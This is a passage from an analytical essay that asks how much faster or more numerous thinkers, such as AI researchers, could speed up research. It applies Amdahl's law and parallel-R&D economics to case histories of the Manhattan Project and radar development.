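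Trammell still expects a limit to what additional thinkers can contribute at any given time, because two teams that produce the same blueprint have achieved no more than one. Copies of one model may also share its blind spots. He suggests that one Einstein alongside one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins. Some work also has to be done in sequence, whoever does it. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

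*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, holding tools, prompts and computing budgets equal. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

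The total amount of thought in these experiments was fixed whatever the team's size, and the results measure success rates instead of time, so they provide little evidence about what a hundred times as much thought would do. They show that splitting up a chain of reasoning lowers the success rate even for machines that need no training or sleep. Amdahl estimated a similar loss for hardware, where two processors sharing one memory would need 2.2 times the equipment of a single processor and give 1.8 times the performance.

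Greenblatt and Lifland try to allow for such losses. In their arithmetic, going from 4,000 researchers to 200,000 multiplies useful labour by 50 to the power 0.3, or about 3.2. A fiftyfold increase in speed is not discounted this way, because a faster thinker finishes a chain of inferences sooner, while adding more thinkers does not shorten it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* reaches a related result for people who direct AI agents. The best team size falls as the agents improve, because each person produces more that the others have to keep up with.

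### When numbers help more

More thinkers can save more time than faster ones when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose the 20 cycles in the model are 20 guesses, and no result helps anyone choose the next. Twenty teams could try them all at once and finish in 6 weeks, though they would need 20 laboratories. A single team of instant thinkers might need 80 weeks.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells and extends a case like this that the economist Richard Nelson worked through in 1961. An air force wants a new fighter. Building a prototype takes 20 months, costs $10 million and shows whether the design is good or poor. A design has a 40 percent chance of being good. Developing a good design takes another 20 months and $50 million, while developing a poor one takes another 50 months and $100 million. The air force develops a good design if it has one and otherwise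 develops a poor one.

| Strategy | Expected months | Expected cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 58 | 90 |
| Two at once | 50.8 | 88 |
| Three at once | 46.5 | 90.8 |
| Five at once | 42.3 | 103.9 |
| Up to three, one after another | 65.7 | 80.4 |

The second prototype saves over seven months and also lowers the expected cost, because it often spares the air force a poor design. Later prototypes save less and less. Even unlimited prototypes could not bring the expected time below 40 months, since somebody still has to build the first prototype and then develop the aircraft. Trying rival routes can therefore speed up this project by a factor of at most 1.45.

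*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) advised the US Air Force to run rival projects when it seeks a large advance, the best route is very uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Scherer adds that the case for running projects one after another is stronger when one attempt teaches the next team something. DuPont's chemists made 81 related compounds while developing nylon and took five of them further. The American government at first backed five methods of making material for an atomic bomb, and in May 1942 it expected each method to cost about $100 million. More thinkers would make it easier to propose a sixth method, but they would not by themselves pay for or build the plant.

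### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume that stages do not overlap. If they do, f has to be thinking's share of the critical path, and using its share of all recorded work can give a badly wrong answer. In the invented project with the ministry and the plant, design made up 11 percent of the recorded durations, which would give a ceiling of 1.125, but instant design saved nothing. The cycle model has the same weakness because researchers often plan the next experiment while the current one runs. When they do, faster thinking saves less than the table shows.

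The formulas also use past shares to predict future ones. Duraisamy, who used Amdahl's law to compare mathematics with aviation, concedes that the proportions could shift once AI crosses some threshold of ability, and that better reasoning might also produce tools for the physical bottlenecks. Amdahl noted that computer designers had got past one obstacle after another, but he thought it hard to foresee how they would deal with the next, because any obstacle with an obvious solution would already have been removed.

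Finally, Amdahl's formula assumes that the work stays the same, but people given a faster tool usually change what they do with it. John Gustafson made this point in reply to Amdahl in 1988, noting that users run bigger problems on bigger computers. A May note by METR (2026) describes how this change affects measurements of AI's benefit. Suppose a researcher spends one hour of an eight-hour day drawing charts, until AI makes charts ten times as fast. Her old day's work now takes 7.1 hours, a speedup of 1.13, which is the figure Amdahl's formula gives. But because charts are now quicker to make, she starts spending four hours a day on them. Her new day's work would have taken 44 hours without AI, which looks like a speedup of 5.5. METR argues that the gain in value lies between the two figures, since many of the extra charts were not worth making before.

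The more easily one kind of work can replace another, the more the lower figure understates the gain. Jones's model of research includes Amdahl's formula as the extreme case, in which no such replacement is possible. If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive, research goes 1.5 times as fast in that case and 2.25 times as fast in the milder case that Jones uses as his main example.

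## Where did the years between nuclear fission and the atomic bomb go?

Fission was discovered 80 months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and 50 of those months passed before the United States broke ground on the first plants that would make material for a bomb. Ord divides the time into three periods by the government's level of commitment: none for half a year, minor for three years and major for three. But by his own dates the first period lasted nine or ten months, because President Roosevelt's Uranium Committee did not meet until October 1939.

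How much time faster thinkers could have saved also depends on what was delaying the work in each year between the discovery of fission and the atomic bomb.

### From fission to commitment

The science moved quickly at first. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory of fission within weeks of its discovery. By late April 1939 a team in Paris had published measurements showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction.

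The next experiment had to wait for money. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, then at Columbia University, wanted to know whether graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a reactor. Szilard began asking companies for their purest graphite in July 1939, according to *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024). The Uranium Committee recommended buying four tons on 1 November, but the government didn't pay out its first $6,000 until February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Several tons arrived in March, and Fermi's group had its measurement in April. After a wait of about seven months for the money, the work took about two months.

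The most useful calculation of the period needed hardly any money. In March 1940 Frisch, by then in Birmingham, and Rudolf Peierls, another refugee physicist, wrote a memorandum explaining how a uranium bomb could work. A French physicist had published an estimate that such a bomb would need tons of uranium. Frisch and Peierls realised that a few kilograms might be enough if somebody could separate the rare isotope uranium-235. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) say in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that the memorandum apparently took a few days. It seriously underestimated the amount of uranium needed, but its essential physics was correct and it gave a government something to act on.

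It isn't obvious whether the eleven months between the Paris measurements and the memorandum count as thinking time or institutional delay. The missing step was a calculation that took a few days of work, but hardly anyone was trying to make it. More thinkers might have helped, because one of them might have asked the right question sooner, but faster thinkers would not have helped if they had all been busy with other questions.

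The memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, which took until July 1941 to turn the idea into a plan. The committee expected a bomb in about two years. It put the cost of a plant that could supply ten bombs a year at $20 million. Ord estimates that the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than forty times as much.

In reviews in May and July 1941, American experts could not promise a weapon soon, partly because of a mistake in reasoning. Ord writes that for two years the American programme considered only bombs that used slow neutrons, which would not have worked. *The Manhattan Project* states that physicists knew by 1940 that a bomb needed fast neutrons, but it also reports that the May 1941 review discussed bombs only in connection with slow ones. Some American physicists apparently had the right answer before the government's advisers did.

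Ord blames much of the delay on Lyman Briggs, the head of the Uranium Committee, who filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. But Briggs doesn't account for the whole delay, because Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, had a draft of the report in July 1941. Bush discussed it with Roosevelt on 9 October. A third expert review came in on 6 November, Bush forwarded it on 27 November, and Roosevelt returned his "OK" on 19 January 1942. Checking, persuading and approving took up nearly all of those six months.

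The following eight months are harder to classify. Laboratories in New York, Berkeley and Chicago were testing rival ways of making bomb material, and the project needed their results before it could choose. But the Army also put off buying a site in Tennessee that summer, while the scientists pressed for it. Groves arranged the purchase within two days of his appointment.

### The uranium bomb after 1942

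Once Groves was in charge, the project's leaders stopped waiting for some experiments. In November 1942 they decided to go straight from laboratory results to full-size factories, without the usual pilot plants. On 1 December, Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction for the plutonium route, a day before Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

Skipping the pilot plants moved some of the experimenting into the factories. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, builders broke ground for an electromagnetic plant on 18 February 1943, a month before the engineers settled its design. At one point the draughtsmen could not produce blueprints as fast as the builders needed them. The first production units started up that autumn with leaking tanks, failed welds and short-circuiting magnets, and in December Groves shut the first one down. The first four units did not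 run together until April 1944, four months late. Some of that delay was experiment time, because the staff were learning from the production units what a pilot plant would have shown them.

From then on, the uranium bomb mainly waited for uranium. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, froze the bomb's design in February 1945. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, uses a declassified graph to work out how much enriched uranium had reached the laboratory by various dates:

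| Date | Enriched uranium shipped, as a share of one bomb |
|---|---|
| 7 October 1944 | 0.04 |
| 19 November 1944 | 0.08 |
| 4 March 1945 | 0.41 |
| 22 April 1945 | 0.60 |
| 20 May 1945 | 0.70 |
| 17 July 1945 | 1.00 |
| 12 August 1945 | 1.26 |

When the design was ready, Oak Ridge had shipped less than half of the material for one bomb. The rest took until mid-July, about five months later, so having more physicists work on the weapon itself would not have brought the bombing of Hiroshima forward.

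Physicists working on the factories might have saved time by thinking sooner of combining two enrichment processes. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, and official reviews in 1940, 1942 and early 1943 all treated it as a minor or inferior option. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested feeding its product into the electromagnetic plant. Groves immediately saw the value of this, and he gave a contractor 90 days from 27 September to get a thermal diffusion plant running, with steam from a power station that was already nearly complete. The suggestion doesn't seem to have depended on any discovery made in 1944. If somebody had proposed it a year earlier, the enriched uranium would probably have arrived sooner, although it is hard to say by how much.

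The director of a Belgian mining company unintentionally prevented one possible production delay. He had already stored 1,200 tons of exceptionally rich Congolese uranium ore on Staten Island to keep it from the Germans. *Bez roznětu* (Ulvr 2024), a Czech study of alternative histories of the bomb, quotes Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, who thought that without the company's stocks there would have been too little uranium to justify building the large plants.

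### The plutonium bomb after 1942

The plutonium came from reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, where the government began acquiring land in February 1943. Popp and colleagues report that the construction camp held 5,300 workers that November and 45,000 by July 1944. So many workers left that DuPont hired more than 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500 at work. The first reactor started in late September 1944 but soon shut down for a while because a fission by-product was absorbing its neutrons. The other two started in December and February. Ulvr dates the first delivery of plutonium to Los Alamos to 2 February 1945, two years after work on the site began.

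In mid-1944 the weapon's designers learned that plutonium from a reactor would not work in the kind of weapon they had planned, so they had to develop a much harder alternative. Ord thinks they probably could not have done this in time without the expertise of John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The work took about a year of calculation and trials and ended with the full-scale test of 16 July 1945.

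Wellerstein's reading of another declassified graph suggests that Los Alamos had received about a quarter of a bomb's worth of plutonium by 9 May 1945, and did not have a full bomb's worth until 30 May. Even if the designers had solved every problem in the summer of 1944, they would not have had enough plutonium for a bomb for most of another year. This year of research can therefore have delayed the test by at most the 47 days between 30 May and 16 July. Some of those days were spent processing the plutonium and preparing the test site, which would have been necessary even if the design had been finished earlier.

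| Date | What the uranium bomb was waiting for | What the plutonium bomb was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1942 | A choice between enrichment methods | A reactor design |
| Late 1943 | A working electromagnetic plant | Construction at Hanford |
| Late 1944 | Enriched uranium | Plutonium, with weapon development close behind |
| March 1945 | Enriched uranium | Plutonium, with weapon development close behind |
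| June 1945 | Enriched uranium | Weapon trials and preparation of the test |

Enough uranium for one bomb was ready on 17 July, one day after the plutonium test. Ord attributes part of this near-tie to good scheduling, since Groves could move resources to whichever bomb was falling behind. Either bomb would have given the United States an atomic weapon, so each route was a backup for the other. Without the uranium bomb, and with everything else unchanged, the first atomic attack might have come only three days later, at Nagasaki, but nobody could have known that in 1942.

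### Why research took 8 percent of the money

Ord attributes 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's costs to Oak Ridge and 20 percent to Hanford. Los Alamos took 4 percent and other research and development another 4 percent, so science accounted for about 8 percent. Construction took about two thirds of both the money and the roughly 220,000 person-years of labour. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on it over the whole period.

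The project spent less than 1 percent of its money in the 45 months before September 1942, which make up 56 percent of the time between fission and the bomb. It spent about half of its money in 1944 alone, which makes up 15 percent of that time. Any division by money therefore mostly describes 1943 to 1945 and gives almost no weight to the years when the Uranium Committee was in charge, so it does not show that thinking took 8 percent of the time.

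Differences in price also distort the division. A theoretical physicist needs little more than a salary, while the electromagnetic plant needed so much conducting metal that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. The 8 percent also includes a great deal of experimenting, and much of the research ran alongside construction without delaying the project. Thinking could therefore account for more or less than 8 percent of the critical path.

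Ord suggests sorting the project's tasks by whether they needed "insight" or "grind". Insight is sudden progress by very talented people, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress that money and less skilled labour can buy. He warns that cost understates the difficulty of insight, because scientists were scarce and no government could have hired many more of the best ones during the war.

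Insight is different from thinking time, though. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum was a major insight that took days to write, while drawing the blueprints for Oak Ridge was routine grind that sometimes held up the builders. Ord's distinction is most useful for judging how much extra workers of a given kind could have helped. More ordinary engineers might have sped up the blueprints, but thermal diffusion had to wait until somebody saw a new use for it.

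### Could the bomb have come sooner?

Wellerstein (2013) argues in *Would the atomic bomb have been used against Germany?* that the date serious production started mattered most. He suggests that the bomb might have been ready by July 1944 if the Americans had become convinced in 1940 instead of 1941. He sees no reason why they could not have been convinced in 1940, since British scientists already were.

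Ulvr disagrees, pointing out that the Manhattan Project used earlier British results and later the British scientists themselves. American research was also receiving hundreds of thousands of dollars by July 1940, so he does not accept that the government failed to take the subject seriously. He thinks it unlikely that the bomb could have been built even months earlier.

Both have a point. Wellerstein's date is right only if every later step could have moved forward by a full year, and some steps depended on results that did not yet exist. Seaborg's group identified plutonium only in February 1941 and did not show how readily it split until May. In 1940, one electromagnetic separator would have taken 27,000 years to produce a gram of uranium-235. But these results came from poorly funded laboratories, and more money would have brought at least some of them forward. Ulvr's objections show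 that the gain would probably have been less than a year, but not that there would have been no gain.

Szilard blamed the slow American start for the loss of about a year, and the history of graphite partly supports him. In early 1941 he was pressing manufacturers to remove boron, which absorbs neutrons, from their graphite, but National Carbon told him this would take more research than it cared to do. In 1942 the project offered National Carbon the highest wartime priority, and the War Production Board took over the company's capacity within a week. The last shipment of the purer graphite arrived on 2 December, and Fermi's reactor started the same day. That looks like a year or more of institutional delay on the reactor. However, the purer graphite also depended on an unusually pure raw material from a Pennsylvania oil company, which the physicists took up only in the winter of 1941–42.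 And an earlier reactor would have brought the plutonium bomb forward only if DuPont and the Army had also been ready to build Hanford earlier.

Teller blamed a bad technical choice. In Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford recalls Teller telling him over lunch that Groves had delayed the project by about a year when, in 1942, he chose gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a fine barrier, over the centrifuge, which spins it. Benford believes another six months would have solved the centrifuge's problems, "without question", and that a bomb would have been ready by the spring of 1944.

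This is the weakest of the claims about lost time. Benford heard it decades after the events, and his father-in-law had worked on the centrifuge. *The Manhattan Project* describes centrifuges that kept breaking from severe vibration and gives an estimate that a plant would need tens of thousands of them. Popp and colleagues date the end of American centrifuge research to late 1943. If they are right, the research did continue for more than the extra six months, though at low priority, and it didn't lead to a production machine.

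Ord is more sympathetic to the centrifuge. Small teams made it work after the war with fairly minor innovations, and he thinks the wartime engineers committed too early to a poor basic design. But even with a working machine in May 1943, they would still have had to build a plant and enrich the uranium. The electromagnetic plant took 29 months from groundbreaking to the last of the uranium for one bomb, and a centrifuge plant would have had to do the same in about a year.

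Popp and colleagues find it "quite conceivable" that a well-organised and well-funded programme could have done the groundwork of the first three years much faster, and cite the few days that Frisch and Peierls needed for their memorandum. The memorandum is only one piece of that groundwork, but we can roughly estimate the maximum saving. If somebody had made the calculation in April 1939, the detailed study had taken the same 16 months as in Britain, and full commitment had followed at once, Groves could have been appointed in August 1940. At the actual pace from his appointment onwards, the bomb would have been ready in July 1943, 25 months early. Given the state of uranium separation in 1940, the real saving would surely have been smaller.

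### Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union

Other countries trying to build a bomb faced different obstacles. Britain had the calculation in 1940 and a plan in 1941, but it could not spare the industrial capacity to carry out the plan during the war and did not test its own bomb until 1952.

Germany spent about two billion marks on the V-2 rocket and only an estimated ten million on nuclear research. Popp and colleagues think a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. A few plutonium bombs might just have been possible by 1944 if a determined programme had started around mid-1940. Popp and colleagues believe German physicists were more than capable of writing an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, but none did, and nobody asked them to. German and American reactor experiments were at a similar stage in mid-1942. By then the German army had reviewed its project and handed it to a civilian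 body, because it did not expect a result in time for the war.

Many accounts give a different reason for the German failure, but it is probably wrong. In the usual version, which Ord repeats, the physicist Walther Bothe wrongly measured graphite as a poor material for reactors in 1941, and the Germans never rechecked it. They then relied on heavy water, whose only large source was a plant in Norway that the Allies sabotaged repeatedly. If true, this would be a clear example of a reasoning error that caused years of delay.

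Park and colleagues recalculated Bothe's result with modern data and found that he had overestimated the absorption of neutrons in his sample by about a fifth, because he used a wrong value for how carbon scatters them. Fermi used the same wrong value. But the German graphite contained more boron than any graphite that Fermi considered, and a reactor built from it would have been impractically large. Germany had no source of purer coke, the raw material for graphite, and was short of coke for its steelworks. Giving up on graphite was therefore a sensible response to a shortage of materials that better reasoning would not have removed.

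The Soviet Union is a better example of a mistake that caused delay. In 1940 its physicists assumed a uniform mixture of fuel and graphite, and concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium. They corrected this only in 1943, when spies reported that the Americans and British were planning reactors that used unenriched uranium. The German invasion had also made the programme a lower priority in 1941, so the mistake does not account for the whole three years.

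Soviet espionage is also the closest thing to an experiment that removes most of the thinking from a bomb project. By October 1945 spies had supplied thousands of pages, including a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Hiroshima had also proved that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet government immediately expanded its programme. The first Soviet test still took until 1949. Ord cites a common estimate that spying saved one to two years. On that estimate, the programme would otherwise have taken five or six years from 1945, so the stolen knowledge made it 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast. This figure is rough because the documents contained experimental results as well as reasoning, and because the Soviet Union was short of uranium.

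### The division

Working backwards from Hiroshima gives seven stretches:

| Stretch | Months | What the work was waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 – April 1939 | 4 | Theory of fission (1), neutron measurements (3) |
| April 1939 – March 1940 | 11 | A calculation, or anyone's attention to it |
| March 1940 – July 1941 | 16 | Money and attention (at least 6), theory and experiments |
| July 1941 – September 1942 | 14 | Reviews, approval and the Army (at least 8), laboratory comparisons |
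| September 1942 – February 1943 | 5 | Plant design (at least 2), laboratory comparisons |
| February 1943 – July 1945 | 29 | Building and running the plants (at least 23), fixing their faults |
| July – August 1945 | 1 | Delivery and assembly |

The biggest uncertainty in the low and high readings below is the 11 months before the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, which could be all thinking or all institutional delay. The high reading for thinking also includes 5 of the 16 months after the memorandum and 3 months of redesign at Oak Ridge.

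| Months on the critical path (own estimate) | From fission, low | From fission, high | From September 1942, low | From September 1942, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 3 | 25 | 2 | 8 |
| Experiment | 3 | 23 | 0 | 9 |
| Production | 24 | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Institutional | 14 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual total | 80 | 80 | 35 | 35 |
| Amdahl ceiling for thinking | 1.04 | 1.45 | 1.06 | 1.30 |

If thinking had taken no time, the uranium bomb would therefore have been finished at most 1.45 times as fast, counting from the discovery of fission, and at most 1.3 times as fast, counting from when Groves took charge. The limit for the plutonium bomb is similar. Instant thinking after September 1942 would have saved up to 5 months on the reactor design and about 1.5 months at the end, out of 34 months to the test, a speedup of at most 1.24 times. Removing institutional delay alone would have saved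 between 14 and 41 months. Saving 41 months would have roughly doubled the speed of the whole project.

These ceilings assume that better thinkers would not have shortened the factory work, and thermal diffusion is a reason to doubt that. They also depend on counting from December 1938. Fermi had split uranium atoms in 1934 without recognising it, and the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and few people paid attention. If those four years count as thinking time, the highest ceiling rises from 1.45 to about 2.3.

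## Where did the years go in the development of radar?

Radar finds ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and picking up their echoes. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz showed in 1886 that solid objects reflect radio waves. In 1904 the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device that used such reflections to warn of nearby ships. He demonstrated it that year on the Rhine at Cologne, where it rang a bell as a boat approached. Yet no country had a chain of radar stations operating until the late 1930s.

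Radar has two lead times, because the early and later sets depended on different inventions. The first runs from the first naval observations of radio echoes to Chain Home, the line of coastal stations that warned Britain of German bombers. The second runs from the cavity magnetron, a 1940 valve that produced powerful radio waves only about ten centimetres long, to the use of radar with those waves to aim anti-aircraft guns in battle.

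### Neglect or missing parts before 1935?

Hülsmeyer found no buyers among navies or shipping lines, but he also had no way to amplify a weak echo. The valve, or vacuum tube, did not become a practical amplifier until about 1912.

The US Navy missed a better chance in September 1922. Two of its radio engineers, Albert Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, were sending signals across the Potomac when a wooden steamer passed and made them fade in and out. Within days Taylor wrote to the Bureau of Engineering, suggesting that destroyers some miles apart could use the effect to detect an enemy ship passing between them in fog or darkness. The Bureau never replied (Allison, *New Eye for the Navy*, 1981).

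The head of the Bureau's radio division later explained that no valve could generate short enough waves for a system that would be practical on ships or planes, and that the Bureau had little money and more urgent projects. Allison thinks the Bureau's decision, rather than any technical difficulty, stopped the work. But he adds that Taylor and Young didn't press their case very hard, and that a crude early device might have put the Navy off developing a better one.

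The limits of valves are a convincing excuse for 1922, when Taylor and Young had to run a 50-watt valve far above the frequencies it was designed for, but a much less convincing one a few years later, at least for a large station on land. By the end of 1926 the Marconi company was running powerful short-wave transmitters between Britain and Canada, and Robert Watson-Watt, a Scottish radio physicist, was already locating thunderstorms with cathode-ray tubes, the type of display later used in televisions.

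A way to measure distance existed too. In 1925 Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution sent short radio pulses up to the ionosphere, a reflecting layer high in the atmosphere, and timed their return. The Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, a 1945 official American report, calls this the first use of the principle behind modern radar. Young took part in those experiments. In 1930 he and Taylor noticed that aircraft also reflected radio waves, but he didn't propose using pulses to find them until late 1933. In between, their laboratory worked with continuous waves, which needed a transmitter and a receiver far apart and so were of little use on a ship.

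Young had most of what he needed to make the connection, but hardly anyone was being paid to look for it, and for much of the period there was little demand, so those eight years can't simply be counted as thinking time. According to the Joint Board's report, aircraft became so fast in the 1930s that listening for their engines no longer gave enough warning.

Even earlier, in January 1931, W. A. S. Butement and P. E. Pollard of a British army research establishment proposed a pulsed radio set to detect ships from the coast. The War Office wasn't interested. Butement and Pollard's experimental apparatus used waves half a metre long, which the valves of the time could produce only weakly, so this case also combines neglect with a lack of suitable parts.

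Neglect by one government office cannot explain the whole gap, because several countries were late by about the same amount. The idea of detecting aircraft with pulses arose almost simultaneously in America, Britain, France and Germany, according to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy. These countries had similar valves, used the same method to study the ionosphere and were all worried about bombers. A reasonable guess is that missing components account for about the first four of the twelve years between Taylor's letter and 1935. Lack of interest and a missing idea account for the rest, but nobody can now tell how much each contributed.

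### From Daventry to Chain Home

Britain's radar programme began in January 1935, when the Air Ministry asked Watson-Watt whether radio waves could disable an aircraft or its crew. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that this would take far too much power, but then worked out that a bomber should reflect enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect it. As with the Frisch-Peierls memorandum on the atomic bomb, the work was quick once somebody had asked for it, and took a few weeks at most.

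On 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt and Wilkins used a receiver in a van near the BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry to detect a bomber at distances of up to about eight miles. The test used continuous waves, not pulses, and the physics was much the same as in Taylor and Young's 1930 observations. The test mattered because Hugh Dowding, who was responsible for the Royal Air Force's research, had wanted a demonstration before he would release money.

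A small team moved to Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, in May 1935. By the end of the year it was detecting aircraft at around 60 miles. The Treasury agreed in December to pay for five stations, and in August 1937, with three working, it approved a chain of about twenty. That chain was on watch when war broke out in September 1939, 55 months after the Daventry test. It took ten of those months to get from a demonstration to a useful range, and most of the other 45 were spent building stations and making them work.

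The United States had been slightly ahead. In December 1934 Robert Page of the Naval Research Laboratory picked up pulse echoes from a small plane flying over the Potomac. The screen showed only a confused wobble, and the plane had to come so close that it would have been easier to see or hear. Page told Allison that he needed a couple of days to get over his disappointment. Money then came slowly. Congress provided $100,000 in 1935, senior officials gave the project their full support after a visit in February 1937, and the Navy placed its first contract, for six sets, in October 1939.

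America was two months ahead of Britain at the end of 1934 but months behind by 1939. Part of the reason is that radar was harder to put on a ship than on land. The laboratory tried a set on an old destroyer in April 1937, then took until December 1938 to design and build one suitable for a battleship. Britain also had a more obvious use for early warning, and its government paid for stations before the engineers had finished improving them.

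### The third best

Watson-Watt liked to say that engineers should give the forces the third-best design, because the second best comes too late and the best never comes. Chain Home followed this rule. It used waves of ten metres or more, because high-power transmitters for them already existed. These long waves required masts up to 360 feet high, and the stations floodlit the sky instead of sweeping it with a narrow beam. Chain Home often missed low-flying aircraft and could not track raiders once they had crossed the coast.

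The US Army's early work shows the risk of pursuing a better technology before it is feasible. *MIT Radiation Laboratory*, an encyclopedia article, explains that William Blair, who ran the Signal Corps laboratories, believed anti-aircraft guns needed the precision of very short waves. He was right, but nobody could generate such waves with enough power until 1940. In 1934 he reported that the radio method needed a new approach. His laboratories built their first complete pulse radar in 1936, using longer waves. *Radar demonstration transforms the Army* (Thompson, 2025) describes a demonstration at Fort Monmouth in May 1937, after which the laboratories won substantial funding.

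Chain Home's design time was short partly because Watson-Watt refused to spend longer on it. Faster thinkers would probably not have got the stations built much sooner, but they might have produced a better design by the same date. A calculation based only on finishing dates would leave out that gain. The gain would have been limited, though, because a better design would still have needed valves that somebody had developed and could make.

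Britain could leave improvements until later. From late 1939 it added Chain Home Low, which used waves of about one and a half metres to detect low-flying aircraft. It grew out of a coast-defence set that Butement had helped to develop, eight years after the War Office turned down his first proposal. *MIT Radiation Laboratory* reports that when British and American officials compared notes in September 1940, they found that Chain Home Low and the US Navy's CXAM set operated on the same frequency and shared key features. Two separate teams with similar components had reached nearly the same design, which suggests that good designers were not the scarcest resource in long-wave radar.

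### Control rooms and operators

A radar station could report that aircraft were approaching, but fighter pilots needed to know where to fly. To work that out, operators had to judge the aircraft's height and number from a flickering trace, and plotters had to reconcile conflicting reports of the same raid from neighbouring stations. Controllers then had to choose which squadrons to send and direct them by radio.

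The Royal Air Force started working this out before it had a radar chain. In trials at Biggin Hill, south of London, from August 1936, controllers practised guiding fighters towards bombers using the kind of information radar was expected to supply. Much of the organisational work could therefore be done while the stations were being built, so it probably added little to the 55 months.

But the system was not finished by September 1939. On the war's fourth day, it misidentified British aircraft as raiders, and Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes. *Radar in World War II* says radar was fully integrated into Britain's air defence by mid-1940, in time for the Battle of Britain. If effective use means this integrated system rather than a working chain of stations, the lead time from Daventry is about ten months longer.

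The attack on Pearl Harbor is the best-known case of radar being used without such a system. On 7 December 1941, two American soldiers with a mobile radar on Oahu detected the Japanese aircraft about 130 miles away, nearly an hour before the bombs fell. They telephoned the information centre, but nobody had yet built an organisation that could act on such a warning, and an inexperienced officer there assumed the echoes came from American bombers due that morning.

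### The cavity magnetron

Short waves allow a small aerial to produce a narrow beam, so they are much better for aiming guns or fitting radar into an aircraft. The missing part was a source with enough power. At the University of Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot began work on the problem in late 1939 and first ran their cavity magnetron on 21 February 1940. (Frisch, who was at the same university, had time to think about bombs partly because, as an enemy alien, he could not join the secret radar work.)

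The magnetron seems to be a good idea that could have come sooner. Soviet engineers built a similar device in 1936 and 1937 that produced a few hundred watts at about the same wavelength. They did not publish until 1940, and nobody used it to build a radar in the meantime. If someone in Britain had thought of Randall and Boot's idea three years earlier, the materials to build it would probably have been available.

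Turning the laboratory device into something a factory could make took only a few months. The Birmingham version needed constant pumping to maintain its vacuum. According to slides from the University of Edinburgh (2024), the General Electric Company in Wembley reached 500 watts on 16 May, redesigned the device on 29 June and reached 25 kilowatts within months.

In September 1940 a British delegation led by Henry Tizard took one of these magnetrons to Washington. American laboratories had copies within weeks, and in October the government set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to build radars around it. The laboratory grew from a few dozen physicists to 3,500 people in 1945, when it was spending close to $4 million a month, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It developed more than 100 radar systems, and industry produced $1.5 billion worth of equipment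 to its designs. As with the atomic bomb, manufacturing cost far more than research, though radar needed no single plant on the scale of the bomb's. Much of the extra staff worked on developing more kinds of radar at once rather than on finishing any one of them sooner.

### The SCR-584 from prototype to combat

The SCR-584, which aimed anti-aircraft guns, was one of the laboratory's first projects. Alfred Loomis, who led the American committee on microwave radar, wanted it to follow an aircraft automatically so that it would need fewer operators. Lee Davenport, a 25-year-old doctoral student who was good at building complicated apparatus, joined in November 1940 to help build it.

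By 31 May 1941 a prototype on a roof at MIT could track a plane automatically. The team tested it by connecting it to a gun turret with a camera in place of the guns. Rebuilding the equipment to fit in a truck took about six more months. In Jacobson's *Dr. Lee Losee Davenport and the Development of Radar in World War II*, Davenport recalls driving it to the Army's proving ground in New Jersey. The test there took place on 7 December 1941, the day of the Pearl Harbor attack.

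The Army tried the truck again in Virginia in February 1942, and on 1 April it saw the whole system, including a new electronic computer from Bell Laboratories that worked out where to point the guns. The next day it ordered more than 1,200 sets. The Army had taken less than four months to accept the prototype.

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the magnetron and taking it to America | February – September 1940 | 7 |
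| Setting up the Radiation Laboratory | September – November 1940 | 2 |
| Design and first prototype | November 1940 – May 1941 | 6 |
| Truck version | May – December 1941 | 7 |
| Field trials and acceptance | December 1941 – April 1942 | 4 |
| Factory tooling and first production set | April 1942 – May 1943 | 13 |
| Approval tests, deliveries and first combat | May 1943 – February 1944 | 9 |

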